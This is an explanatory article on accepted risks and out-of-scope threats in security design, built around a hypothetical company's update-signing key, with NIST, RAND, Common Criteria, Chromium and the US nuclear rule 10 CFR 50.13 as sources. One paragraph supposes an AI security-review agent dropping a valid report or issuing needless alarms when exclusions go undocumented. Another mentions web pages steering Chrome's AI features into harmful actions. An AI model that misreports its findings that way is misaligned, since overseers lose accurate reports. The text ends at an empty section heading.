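# Accepted risks in security design: declaring threats such as state attackers with physical access out of scope

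## What it means to accept a risk and put a threat out of scope

In computer security, an accepted risk is a danger that an organisation knows about and has decided to tolerate. Nearly every system has some, because protection costs money and some attackers can outspend almost any defender. Designers often put the most capable attackers out of scope by stating in writing that the design does not defend against them. An example is a foreign intelligence service with physical access to the machine. Chip makers, AI developers and ordinary software companies all do this. But practitioners use the terms loosely, and "we accept that risk" can mean anything from a chief executive's recorded decision to a passing remark in a meeting.

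A hypothetical software company signs each update before sending it to customers over the internet. A program combines the update with a secret number, the signing key, to produce a digital signature. Customers' computers install an update only if its signature passes a check, so anyone with a copy of the key can make malicious software that those computers will treat as genuine. The company keeps the key on a server with an encrypted disk, in a locked cabinet in a rented data centre. A separate firm operates the data centre and employs the guards and technicians who control the doors. The company's security plan excludes one attacker, a state agency with physical access to that server.

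### What the plan leaves out

The plan is a threat model, a written account of what the company protects, from whom, and under which assumptions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a kind of risk assessment that looks at both the attack and the defence side of some entity, which may be a whole computing environment or a single piece of data, such as a signing key. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft that NIST still planned to finalise as of early 2025, focuses on selected data within a system. For the company, this means considering every place the key is stored or used. The key is on the disk, in the server's memory whenever the company signs an update, and possibly in a backup in somebody's safe. The exclusion applies only to the server, so it does not cover a backup kept elsewhere.

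Physical access means the ability to touch, open or replace the hardware, or to attach equipment to it. Someone who can only touch the server can pull out a cable. Someone who can open it can take the disk, although the encryption should make the disk useless on its own. An attacker who can attach equipment to the running server may be able to read the key from memory, where the server holds it in usable form while signing, and one who can replace the server can leave a doctored copy in its place. The company's exclusion covers all four abilities, and the plan has to list them because a reader might otherwise think only of someone pulling out a cable.

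The state agency is an example of what security people call an advanced persistent threat, or APT. NIST's definition of *advanced persistent threat* describes an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can attack by cyber, physical and deceptive means, keeps at its objectives over a long period, and adapts when the defender resists. That mixture of means makes the company's exclusion narrower than it first looks. It has two conditions, a state agency and physical access, and it applies only where both hold. The same agency attacking over the internet is still the company's problem. So is a burglar who breaks into the cabinet. (An agency that bribes a technician falls somewhere in between, and how to describe adversaries precisely enough to settle such cases is a subject of its own.)

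In a published threat model for a home-built tablet computer, Bassill, a British security practitioner, drew a similar line between two attackers who can get at the hardware. The model covers an opportunistic thief who takes the tablet from a hotel room. Bassill's defenses against the thief are strong disk encryption and a planned switch that wipes a decryption key if someone removes the lid improperly. Bassill explicitly excludes a state adversary who targets the owner and has already reached the supply chain, reasoning that such an adversary, given a year, would succeed whatever the owner built.

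Residual risk is the danger that remains once the protections are in place. Most of the definitions in NIST's glossary refer to the risk remaining after security measures, but one defines *residual risk* as the risk that remains after responses "have been documented and performed", which makes documentation part of the process. The company's residual risk includes an attack on the cabinet by the state agency. It also includes attacks that the plan does cover, because a lock and an encrypted disk make a burglar unlikely to succeed but don't rule it out.

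### Five things that people confuse

Much of the confusion about accepted risks comes from treating five different situations as one. Here is a sentence the company might write in each.

| Situation | The company's sentence |
|---|---|
| Excluding a threat | "The design does not protect the signing key from a state agency that can touch, open or replace the server or attach equipment to it." |
| Accepting a risk | "The chief technology officer has decided that the company will bear the risk of such an agency copying the key." |
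| Assuming a condition | "We rely on the data centre's operator to keep the cabinet locked and to admit only people on our list." |
| Transferring a risk | "Our insurer will pay up to $5 million towards replacing a stolen key and compensating customers." |
| Never having considered the threat | "None of us had asked who else could open the cabinet." (Written after a theft.) |

An exclusion describes the design, while an acceptance records a decision by a person. Either can exist without the other. An engineer can type "physical attacks are out of scope" into a design document on a quiet afternoon, and the sentence may be perfectly accurate although nobody with authority over the company's money or reputation has agreed to anything. An accepted risk, properly so called, is a residual risk that a named person with authority has decided to bear, on the record. That person is usually the risk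 owner, the one who answers for the risk. (Who may sign, and in what form, comes later.)

It is just as common to accept a risk while keeping the threat in scope. In *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), NIST gives the example of a personal computer in a company's reception area, which is often unattended. The sample entry multiplies a 75% chance of theft by a $2,000 loss to get an exposure of $1,500. The owner confirms that the computer holds no confidential information, adds a cable lock, and accepts the remaining risk, referring to a signed memo. Theft is still in scope, since the company expects it and has taken a small precaution against it, but the company accepts the remaining risk because it can afford the loss.

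An assumption is a condition that the design relies on but does not enforce, and it can turn out to be false. If the design assumes that the operator's staff keep the server cabinet locked and they leave it open, a burglar whom the company meant to stop can reach the server. A failed assumption therefore weakens the defence against attackers who are in scope. An exclusion states only which threats the design does not address, so it stays true even if a state agency attacks. A company can blur the two by writing "we assume that no state agency will enter the data centre", which reads like a fact about the building but combines an exclusion with a prediction. Writing assumptions down also lets other people check the work. ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline of NIST's risk assessment guide, lists threat sources among the topics on which an organisation should state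 its assumptions, partly to make assessments clearer and more repeatable.

An assumption about the landlord of a rented building is also a choice. NIST's 2011 guide *Managing Information Security Risk* defines trust as a belief that an entity will behave predictably in specified circumstances, and tells organisations to recognise that decisions to trust an outside party "are expressions of acceptable risk". The company therefore accepted a risk when it signed the lease, whether or not anyone recorded it. The guide adds that trust does not generally carry over from one party to the next. The company may have good reason to trust the operator but none to trust the firm that services the operator's air conditioning, whose staff may walk past the same cabinet.

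Transfer moves part of the loss to somebody else, through insurance or a contract. FedVTE, a US government training programme, describes it as shifting responsibility for the risk to a third party such as an insurer or a security provider, which overstates what can be transferred. According to the e-Governance Academy's *Risk Treatment and Security Controls*, an organisation can share the responsibility for managing a risk but cannot normally share the liability for its impact, and NIST makes the same point about the loss of customers' trust. If malicious updates reach a thousand customers, they will hold the software company responsible, even if it is insured. Insurance can help cover the company's costs, but the company would need to check whether the policy pays out when the thief is a government.

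A threat that nobody considered leaves no written record until something goes wrong. NIST describes a similar case, which it calls implicit acceptance, where a risk goes untreated because money ran out, people disagreed, or an owner chose to ignore it, sometimes without the knowledge of others it affects. NIST holds that every risk receives a response, even if the response is a bad one such as burying the matter in a folder. That is a useful warning to managers, but it uses "acceptance" too broadly. An owner who buries a known risk has at least made a choice that someone can later question, but a company that never thought of a threat made no such choice and so did not accept the risk.

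### Where an exclusion fits among the responses to risk

Textbooks usually give four responses to a risk: avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) uses the same list, with "mitigate" in place of "reduce". There are minor variations, such as versions of NIST's definition of *risk response* that list sharing separately from transferring.

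The company could avoid the risk to its signing key by no longer sending automatic updates, the activity that creates the risk. There would then be no key worth stealing, but customers would wait longer for software fixes. The company could reduce the risk by moving the key into a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs updates without releasing the key. This would make the agency's work harder but might not stop it. Insurance would transfer some of the cost. The company would then have to accept whatever risk remained or try something else.

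Risk owners do revisit their decisions, and they combine responses. In one of NIST's worked entries, a natural disaster cuts a company's communication lines. With a 10% likelihood and a $1.5 million loss, the exposure is $150,000, and the owner at first buys insurance for $150,000 a year. According to the entry, the policy will not repair the company's reputation with frustrated customers. A manager then asks what it would cost to fix the problem. Burying the overhead cables would cost $250,000, less than two years of premiums, and the company buries them. If the first entry had read only "out of scope: natural disasters", the manager would probably have had no reason to ask.

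When a company puts an attacker out of scope, it stops reducing the risk from that attacker, but it still has to choose one of the other three responses to the risk that remains. Usually it accepts the risk. NIST defines accepting as taking on a risk that already lies within the organisation's tolerance, the amount of risk its leaders have said they will bear. But companies usually exclude state agencies for Bassill's reason, that nothing affordable would stop them, and a loss the company can't prevent may also be one it can't tolerate. A stolen signing key, for example, could put it out of business. If its leaders have never said that they would tolerate such a loss, then on NIST's account whoever leaves the risk untreated has raised the tolerance without saying so. The honest course is to ask the leaders whether they would tolerate it. They may still accept the risk, rightly or not, or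 they may decide that a key this valuable should not be in a rented building.

The company can still prepare for a risk it has accepted. NIST lets an owner accept a risk and set money aside in case it happens. It also expects the organisation to keep accepted risks in its register, a running list of its risks, and to keep measuring them. The company could keep a specialist firm on call to help it replace the key within a day. This would not make the server harder for the agency to open, but it would give the agency less time to use what it took.

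### Silent gaps and declared gaps

Declaring a threat out of scope changes what everyone except the attacker can do, but it doesn't make the attack easier or harder. Suppose two companies run identical servers in identical cabinets, and only one has written down that it does not defend against a state agency with physical access. The agency can take the key from either company's server in an afternoon, using the same tools.

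Customers can act on a stated exclusion. A hospital may read it and change nothing, while a defence ministry may decide to test every update on an isolated machine first or buy from another supplier. If a company doesn't state the exclusion, its customers will probably assume its general security assurances cover more than they do, and they won't take such precautions.

When a gap is declared, an auditor can ask who agreed to it, whether the operator keeps the cabinet locked, and whether anything has changed since. If the gap is undeclared, the auditor has to discover it first, and then cannot tell whether someone accepted the risk or overlooked it. Company leaders can be unaware of such gaps too, and NIST attributes many notorious incidents to senior people not knowing that managers below them were accepting serious risks.

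The difference also matters when security work is done by an agent, an AI system that reads files, runs tools and acts on a task with limited human supervision. Suppose the company asks an agent to review its signing system, and the agent reports that someone with the right equipment could read the key from memory. If the exclusion is written down, the agent can compare its report with the company's decision. Otherwise it has to guess. It may raise the same alarm every week until people stop reading its reports, or it may conclude that physical attacks do not matter here and drop a report about the burglar, whom the company did mean to stop.

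Declaring a gap has a drawback, since it shows attackers where the defence ends. The drawback looks small for this exclusion, because an agency able to enter a guarded data centre and read a running server's memory will hardly need the company's document to think of doing so. The company can also publish the general statement and keep details, such as which cabinet and which locks, in an internal version. The argument for secrecy is stronger when a gap is easy to exploit and easy to miss, but the company should usually close a gap like that.

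A theft by an excluded attacker is still a security incident, because the exclusion limits what the design promises and doesn't reduce the harm. If the agency steals the signing key, customers' computers will still trust the software it signs, so the company has to withdraw the key, warn its customers, find out what the thief signed, and meet any legal duties to notify. Excluded attackers also belong in the incident plan because, when a technician finds the cabinet forced and a disk missing, nobody knows whether a burglar or a government took it. If staff wait to learn whether the attacker was in scope before they respond, the thief may have the key for months.

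## Describing the adversary by resources, means and access

The company's exclusion depends on telling a state agency from a burglar. But "state agency" is imprecise, because a government employs both people who take chips apart under a microscope and people who send clumsy phishing emails. To draw a line that others can apply, the company has to describe an attacker's resources, means and access.

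Seven properties cover most of what a design needs to state about an adversary: resources, skill, time, knowledge of the target, equipment, kind of access, and willingness to be caught. Skill and knowledge of the target are easy to confuse but need separate entries, because a gifted chip engineer may not know which cabinet holds the server, while a data centre cleaner who knows nothing about chips may. Time includes months of preparation elsewhere as well as the minutes at the cabinet. Willingness to be caught matters most for physical attacks. An alarm will drive off a thief who fears prison but may not stop an armed team backed by a government.

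Attackers can also trade one property for another. More experts or better equipment will shorten an attack, so a limit on time alone means little. Two published scales combine the properties, one to rate a whole operation and the other to rate a single attack.

### RAND's five tiers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, deals with the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work. It sorts attacking operations into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the tier that each should stop. The tiers would work equally well for describing attacks on a signing key.

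| Tier | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 likely stops these |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 likely stops most of these |
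| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less behind them | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider does have access | SL3 likely stops these |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | SL4 likely stops most of these |
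| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state powers | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

The tier titles are only examples, and RAND's definitions take precedence. A government agency that has one employee try leaked passwords for a few weeks is running an OC2 operation. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for the few operations those countries care about most. So a company that excludes "state agencies" without naming a tier has excluded operations with budgets from a few thousand dollars to a billion.

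The budgets cover one operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. RAND warns against estimating an attack's cost from the market price of its tools. A flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one pays much less to use it again. The wording of the security levels also weakens at the top, where RAND expects only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. (A draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, tries to turn that level into requirements.)

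OC3 is an awkward tier for the signing key. RAND groups ten professional criminals with a single disgruntled employee because defending against either takes a similar investment, though it concedes that the measures only partly overlap. A data centre technician with a pass to the room and a criminal gang abroad pose very different problems for someone designing a cabinet, so a plan that uses the tiers should treat insiders and outside criminals separately.

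RAND also drew on interviews with 32 experts to estimate how likely a single operation in each tier is to succeed with each of 38 attack methods. The target is an average technology company with only basic protections, plus any particular defence that the method is aimed at. For direct physical access to sensitive systems, OC3 and OC4 both have a 40 to 60% chance. For breaking through the physical protections of hardware, the chance is at most 20% for OC3, 20 to 40% for OC4, and only 40 to 60% even for OC5. On these figures, governments are not the only attackers with a substantial chance of reaching the machine, perhaps because OC3 includes insiders, but they are more likely to break its physical protections once they have access.

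These figures are rough averages of opinion from 2024. The experts disagreed most about the two highest tiers, and their views on physical attacks also varied widely, so the estimates are least reliable for the attacker that the software company excludes. RAND thinks the estimates may be too low, since officials told it that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

The definitions will probably stay useful for longer than the percentages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the five tiers unchanged for a different asset, the know-how behind AI models. It also allows an organisation to choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. The software company could likewise protect its signing key at a higher level than its office email.

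### Scoring one attack with the Common Criteria

RAND's tiers help a company choose whom to defend against, but they are too broad to determine whether a particular reported weakness is in scope. Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying product security, has a more detailed method. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) scores an attack on five factors and adds the scores. The total, called the attack potential, measures the effort the attack requires.

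| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several distinct fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) 3; sensitive (confined to particular teams) 7; critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
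| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy (under a day's access and fewer than ten samples) 1; moderate (under a month and fewer than 100 samples) 4; difficult (a month or more, or at least 100 samples) 10; none, meaning that the attack cannot work |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised (obtainable without undue effort) 4; bespoke (made to order, restricted or very expensive) 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

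A "sample" is a copy of the product. Attackers often need several because they destroy a few chips while learning how to open one. The last entry for window of opportunity covers attacks that the product's environment makes impossible. If the owner changes a key every week and stealing it takes two weeks, the attack fails however skilled the attacker is. Guard patrols can also stop someone who needs two undisturbed weeks with a machine.

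The total falls into one of five bands. Evaluators test a product at one of the five Common Criteria levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The product fails if an attack succeeds and its total falls in a band that the product must resist at that level.

| Points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
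| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

Suppose a manufacturer aims for level 5 and an evaluator breaks the product with an attack rated at 21 points. The product fails, because level 5 requires resistance to attackers with High potential. If the attack had been rated at 25 points, the product could have passed with the weakness still in it.

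Common Criteria calls such a weakness a *residual vulnerability*, meaning that only an attacker stronger than the assumed one can exploit it. At level 3, for example, this takes at least Moderate attack potential. The term is the closest formal equivalent of an exclusion, since a product can be certified despite a known residual vulnerability. It describes only the product, whereas residual risk also depends on what the product protects and who wants it. A list of residual vulnerabilities may be incomplete because evaluators need not test weaknesses beyond the assumed attack potential, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022).

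The points table has no row for an attacker's willingness to be caught. The window of opportunity covers part of it, because long access raises the chance of detection. Common Criteria discusses motivation separately and states that, except at the extremes, it is difficult to turn motivation into a probability of attack. RAND's percentages take into account whether an attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks, which may be one reason why RAND gives an armed break-in a 20 to 40% chance at OC4 and 60 to 80% at OC5. A plan that relies on the points table should therefore state whether the attacker cares about being seen.

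The points are conventions. Common Criteria states that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology, and it lets evaluators choose values between those in the table. ISO (2026) has since issued a new edition of the matching international standard, but the 2022 methodology remains in use. *Current certifications*, a list from the testing firm Combitech, includes entries from 2026 under that methodology. An official score also requires applying the latest errata.

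### A thief's score and a laboratory's

A thief steals a laptop from one of the company's developers. The disk is not encrypted, so the thief connects it to another computer and reads the files. The company might also buy a hardware security module for its signing key. A state laboratory that wants to extract the key from the module's chip practises on other modules of the same model before it opens the company's own. The circumstances below are invented, and the points come from the table.

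| Factor | Thief and laptop | State laboratory and chip |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | An afternoon: 0 | Nearly five months: 15 |
| Expertise | Proficient with computers: 3 | Chip engineers and cryptographers: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Design documents confined to certain teams at the manufacturer: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | One laptop, under a day: 1 | Thirty chips, three weeks' access: 4 |
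| Equipment | Screwdriver and adapter: 0 | Purpose-built workstation: 7 |
| Total | 4, Basic | 41, Beyond High |

Raters could score several of these entries differently without changing either band. If opening a laptop takes no skill, the thief's total drops to 1. If the manufacturer publishes its designs and the laboratory can get unlimited chips, the laboratory still scores 30. Common Criteria also requires the rater to score the whole attack. If a laboratory has measured only some of the key's bits, the score includes the time it needs to find the rest, perhaps by trying every remaining combination.

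Disk encryption would make the thief's attack fail rather than add points to it. Evaluators give a band only to attacks that succeed, so they would then have to look for another way in, such as guessing the password that unlocks the disk. The laboratory's attack would also fail if staff noticed that the module was gone and withdrew the key the next day, because extracting the key takes three weeks and customers' computers would no longer trust it by then.

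### State or non-state, remote or physical

Attackers may or may not be states, and they may attack over the network or in person. Combining these two scales gives four cases, which make it easier to see which attackers a loosely worded exclusion puts out of scope.

| | Remote | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state | A criminal guesses an employee's password | A thief opens a stolen laptop |
| State | An agency guesses an employee's password | An agency opens the server and copies the signing key |

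A plan that excludes "states" excludes everything a state attacker might do, including routine password guessing. Common Criteria works through a similar case, in which users choose a code of at least four digits, none repeated. There are 5,040 such four-digit codes, or 5,026 if the system bans runs such as 3456. An attacker who can try 60 an hour without locking the terminal needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. The attack scores 1 point, even if an intelligence service carries it out. The company has to stop criminals from doing this anyway, so excluding the intelligence service saves no money. The exclusion also gives a hurried reviewer a reason to ignore a weak login page if its last known attackers worked for a government.

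Excluding "physical access" removes the right-hand column, including the laptop thief. That would be a poor choice, since disk encryption defeats this 4-point attack with little effort. Excluding only state attackers with physical access removes the bottom right cell and keeps password guessing and the thief in scope.

Some attacks combine physical and remote access. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into. Someone needs physical access for a few seconds, and the rest of the attack can be carried out from another country. RAND's experts gave even amateurs a 20 to 40% chance of success at planting portable devices in general. If the company counts plugging in the cable as physical access, a state agency that uses one falls under the exclusion, even though the defence, blocking or disabling the port, is the same one that would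 stop an amateur. The sensible course is to keep attacks that need only brief access and cheap equipment in scope, whoever the attacker is.

The bribed technician's place in the table depends on who the technician is working for and what the technician does. If the technician attaches the agency's equipment to the server, the agency has physical access through the technician, and the plan should state that this counts. If the technician only passes on a password, which the agency then uses over the internet, the attack is remote and stays in scope. A technician who steals the key to sell it, with no state involved, belongs in the top right cell with the thief. The plan should also state whether tampering with equipment before delivery counts as physical access, since nobody from the agency enters the building.

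### Naming the actor or naming the capability

Published threat models differ in whether they name the attacker. The *Threat Model* of Distrust, a security consultancy, has four levels with titles such as "Insiders" and "Nation state actors", and lists capabilities under each. The *Threat Model* of OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project, describes attackers by type of access, proficiency, knowledge and equipment, without naming any actor. It puts physical attacks in scope.

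Actor names are easier to understand than abstract levels. A chief technology officer who doesn't know what "Beyond High" means will know roughly what a foreign intelligence service is. But excluding an actor by name can rule out more than the writer intended. Distrust's nation-state level includes access to any system connected to a network, so a company that excluded the whole level would also stop defending against remote attacks by states. Physical access to every device in the office appears two levels lower, under insiders.

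An attacker is also hard to identify during an attack. Distrust expects states to use deception and cover their tracks, and RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years. When a researcher reports a weakness before any attack, there is no attacker to identify. The researcher can show what an attack would require, which the company can compare with a description of an adversary's capabilities but not with a nationality.

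An actor-based exclusion can also overstate what a design protects against. Taken literally, the company's plan keeps a criminal gang in scope even if it hires the same chip engineers and buys the same workstation as the agency. The design will stop neither the gang nor the agency, but customers who read the exclusion would reasonably expect it to stop the gang.

Capability wording has its own problem because capabilities spread. Common Criteria notes that skilled people sometimes create attack tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If somebody published the state laboratory's method with full instructions, a proficient person following them might need only two weeks, public information, a day with one chip and some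 specialised equipment that anyone can order. That attack would score 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10 points, compared with 41 for the laboratory's.

The smartcard industry's version of the scale makes this drop easier to see. GlobalPlatform (2026), a body that writes standards for secure chips and devices, sets it beside the general table. The smartcard version scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, so an evaluator can see how much of the difficulty disappears once someone has published the method. (Attacks on the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory, raise the same issue and have a section of their own.)

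When an attack method becomes easier, the wording of the exclusion determines whether the attack stays out of scope. If the plan excludes a technique, such as "reading the key with equipment attached to the server", it also excludes a burglar who has bought a kit, even though the company never decided to accept that risk. Excluding "state agencies with physical access" works better because it keeps the burglar in scope. A limit on effort works better still because the company doesn't have to find out who an attacker works for. The company could exclude attacks that score 25 points or more and require someone to open the server, replace it or attach equipment to it, whether in person or through others. The laboratory's original attack would then be out of scope, and the follower's 10-point version would be in scope.

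Applying such a limit requires people who can score attacks, and they will sometimes disagree about attacks near the boundary. The limit also has to cover every factor. OpenPRoT's profile covers attackers up to experts with bespoke equipment but sets no limit on time, so a reader cannot tell whether an attack that takes a year is in scope. For the software company, the best wording probably states the capability as the rule and gives the state agency as an example of who has it today. Who has the capability is an assumption, and it can become false even if the company changes nothing on the server.

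## Deciding whether leaving a threat out is justified

After the software company describes its adversary, it still has to justify leaving that adversary out of scope. The usual explanation is "We can't stop a government", which could mean that no defence exists, that the defences cost too much, or that somebody else should deal with governments. Each claim needs different evidence. Most exclusions rest on one or more of five reasons.

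| Reason for the exclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| No workable defence exists | Nothing the designer could build or buy would change the outcome much |
| Defence costs more than it saves | The losses it prevents, counting everyone whose losses matter, come to less than its price |
| The attacker could already do the harm another way | The same attacker can use the other way at similar cost and risk, and nobody plans to close it |
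| Another body is responsible | That body has taken on the job and is able to do it |
| The attacker would gain little extra | The added harm is small for the people who would suffer it |

### When no defence would work

In the humorous column *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014) makes a well-known case against planning for the strongest attackers. Mickens writes that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", the Mossad being Israel's foreign intelligence service. A good password and some caution about strange emails will probably be enough against everyone else, but nothing will stop the Mossad. The column's serious point is about priorities, since researchers who study exotic remote attacks on pacemakers are not making passwords easier to use, which would help far more people. Likewise, an engineer who spends a year armouring the company's server cabinet cannot spend that time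 fixing its login page.

The advice suits the owner of a personal email account, Mickens's example, better than a company with a signing key, because the email owner bears most of the loss, while a stolen signing key harms customers who had no part in the decision. Mickens also treats the agency as unstoppable, but RAND's experts expected even the strongest attackers to fail fairly often against protected hardware. A defence that an agency can beat may still slow it down enough for somebody to notice, or persuade it to spend its effort elsewhere.

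The argument that a threat has no workable defence is more convincing when it refers to what one particular designer can do. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, excludes "physically-local" attackers on this ground. The *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that someone who has logged in as the user, or can run software with the user's privileges, can alter the browser's program files, change its settings and read the user's data. No application can give a serious guarantee against someone who can rewrite it. Chromium excludes infected machines for the same reason, even though the attacker may be in another country. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* likewise lists local attacks among the reports that don't earn a reward in the bug bounty programme for its Edge browser.

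Other parts of the computer do provide defences. Chromium advises users to encrypt the whole disk in case of theft, lock the screen, and give each person who shares a computer a separate account. It also excludes less where Chrome has more control. Chromium does not count it as a security bug when an employee gets round an employer's browser policy on an ordinary laptop. It may do so on ChromeOS, where the browser is closely tied to the operating system and can offer stronger guarantees.

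The argument that nothing would stop the agency is weaker for the software company than for a browser maker. Chrome has to run on whatever computer the user owns, but the company chose its server, cabinet and building, and could choose others. Even if the present cabinet wouldn't stop the agency, another setup the company could afford might.

### Harm the attacker could do anyway

Chromium's exclusion also rests on another of the five reasons. An intruder who already controls the user's account can read the user's files directly, so a flaw in the browser adds nothing. Chromium reasons in the same way about web pages that cause one of Chrome's AI features to produce a link that leaks information when the user follows it. Pages can already display links of their own, so Chromium sees no new opening for attackers. But it does invite reports of page content that makes an AI feature take harmful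 actions. (The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also publish a list of reports that they don't treat as vulnerabilities, which comes up later in connection with automated agents.)

The same reasoning would not justify the software company leaving physical attacks on its server out of scope. A state agency could avoid opening the server by breaking into a developer's computer and slipping malicious code into an update before the company signs it, but the company has kept remote attacks by states in scope and is trying to close that route. If it later excluded the remote attack because the agency could simply open the server, it would be using each gap to excuse the other and would defend against neither attack.

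The two routes also give the agency different capabilities. Code slipped into an update passes through the company's own systems, where a reviewer may find it, and the agency has to repeat the work for the next update. With a copy of the key, the agency can sign as much software as it likes on its own computers, without the company seeing any of it. The argument that an attacker "could already do the harm" justifies leaving a threat out only if the attacker could already do the same harm with about the same effort and chance of being caught.

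A designer who claims that an attacker would gain little extra admits that the attack would add some harm, but judges that harm to be small. Anthropic does this for certain thieves of its model weights, a case covered in its own section. The judgement depends on knowing what the attacker already has. Designers usually don't know this about an intelligence agency, and they have an interest in guessing high because that makes it easier to justify leaving the threat out.

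### The American nuclear rule

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two nuclear reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because Cuba might bomb the reactors. He argued that the risk of attack had to be judged over the years the reactors would run, from 1970 to 2011, rather than by the world situation in 1967.

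The hearing board admitted Siegel and asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, whether it should consider enemy attack at all. The Commission, which had just approved a proposed rule on the subject, told it not to. The Commission adopted the rule in September 1967 after inviting written comments, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited it in 1975. Under the rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13), an applicant need not provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against attacks by an enemy of the country, including sabotage.

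The Commission defended the exclusion with three arguments. First, a private company could not predict how an enemy would attack or design a reactor to withstand the attack. Second, the military traditionally dealt with such attacks, and all citizens shared the burden. Third, much of the relevant information was secret, and the rest was better not discussed at public hearings. The first two are the familiar claims that no workable defence exists and that another body is responsible. The third is a reason to avoid discussing the threat in public, but not to leave reactors undefended against it. The Commission added that features built for accidents, such as the massive containment around a reactor, could also help in an attack.

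Siegel challenged both the rule and the construction permits in court and lost. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit found no sign that Congress had wanted licensing to consider enemy attack. The judges wrote that Congress expected applicants to prove their plants secure against their "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to use in 1984. They also accepted that such a burden would stifle civil nuclear power altogether. The ruling settled that the Commission had the authority to decide which threats to exclude, but it was not the court's role to judge whether the Commission had chosen correctly.

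A 1957 law, discussed in a footnote to the ruling, had set up insurance and government payments for members of the public injured in reactor accidents, but it excluded claims arising from an act of war. The Commission described the risk of attack as "shared by the nation as a whole", yet the scheme would have paid Siegel's neighbours nothing after a Cuban bombing. The military was responsible for preventing the loss, but the people living near the reactors would have borne much of it.

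Nuclear power plants must be able to defeat the attackers described in the NRC's design basis threat (10 CFR 73.1). These attackers are well trained and willing to kill and to die, and they may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider. The NRC does not publish the exact numbers or weapons. The design basis threat defines attackers by their capability, whereas section 50.13 defines them by who they are, so some attackers may not clearly fall under either. A large terrorist group, for example, might be too strong for the plant's guards without obviously being an "enemy of the United States", although the wording of section 50.13 does extend to enemies other than governments.

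Much of the criticism since September 2001 has concerned that gap, particularly attacks by aircraft. Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* recounts an earlier threat of this kind, in November 1972, when three hijackers forced an airliner to circle the nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash into them. In 2004 campaigners petitioned the NRC to make plants ready for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001, and to require steel shields against aircraft. The NRC had already strengthened the design basis threat in 2003. It wrote a revised version into its regulations in 2007 but left aircraft out, relying mainly on aviation security and the military to stop them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the process in 2006 because the NRC's consultation with industry made it appear that what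 plants thought feasible had shaped the description of the threat.

In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the omission of aircraft from the design basis threat. That same year the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash, so the threat entered the design process without being added to the design basis threat. The original exclusion, Section 50.13, is still in the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, and in August 2007 the NRC adopted the same exclusion for newer types of licence in its *Attacks and destructive acts*.

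The nuclear rule has support that the software company's exclusion lacks. The United States has armed forces whose accepted job is to stop Cuban bombers. A public body made the decision after asking for comments, and one of the people at risk could challenge it in court. The company's government may have a service that hunts foreign spies, but that service hasn't promised to watch a cabinet in a rented data centre and probably doesn't know about it. The data centre's operator has at least signed a contract to control the doors. Before the company writes that someone else is responsible, it should ask that party to state in writing what it will do.

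### What the defence costs and whose losses it prevents

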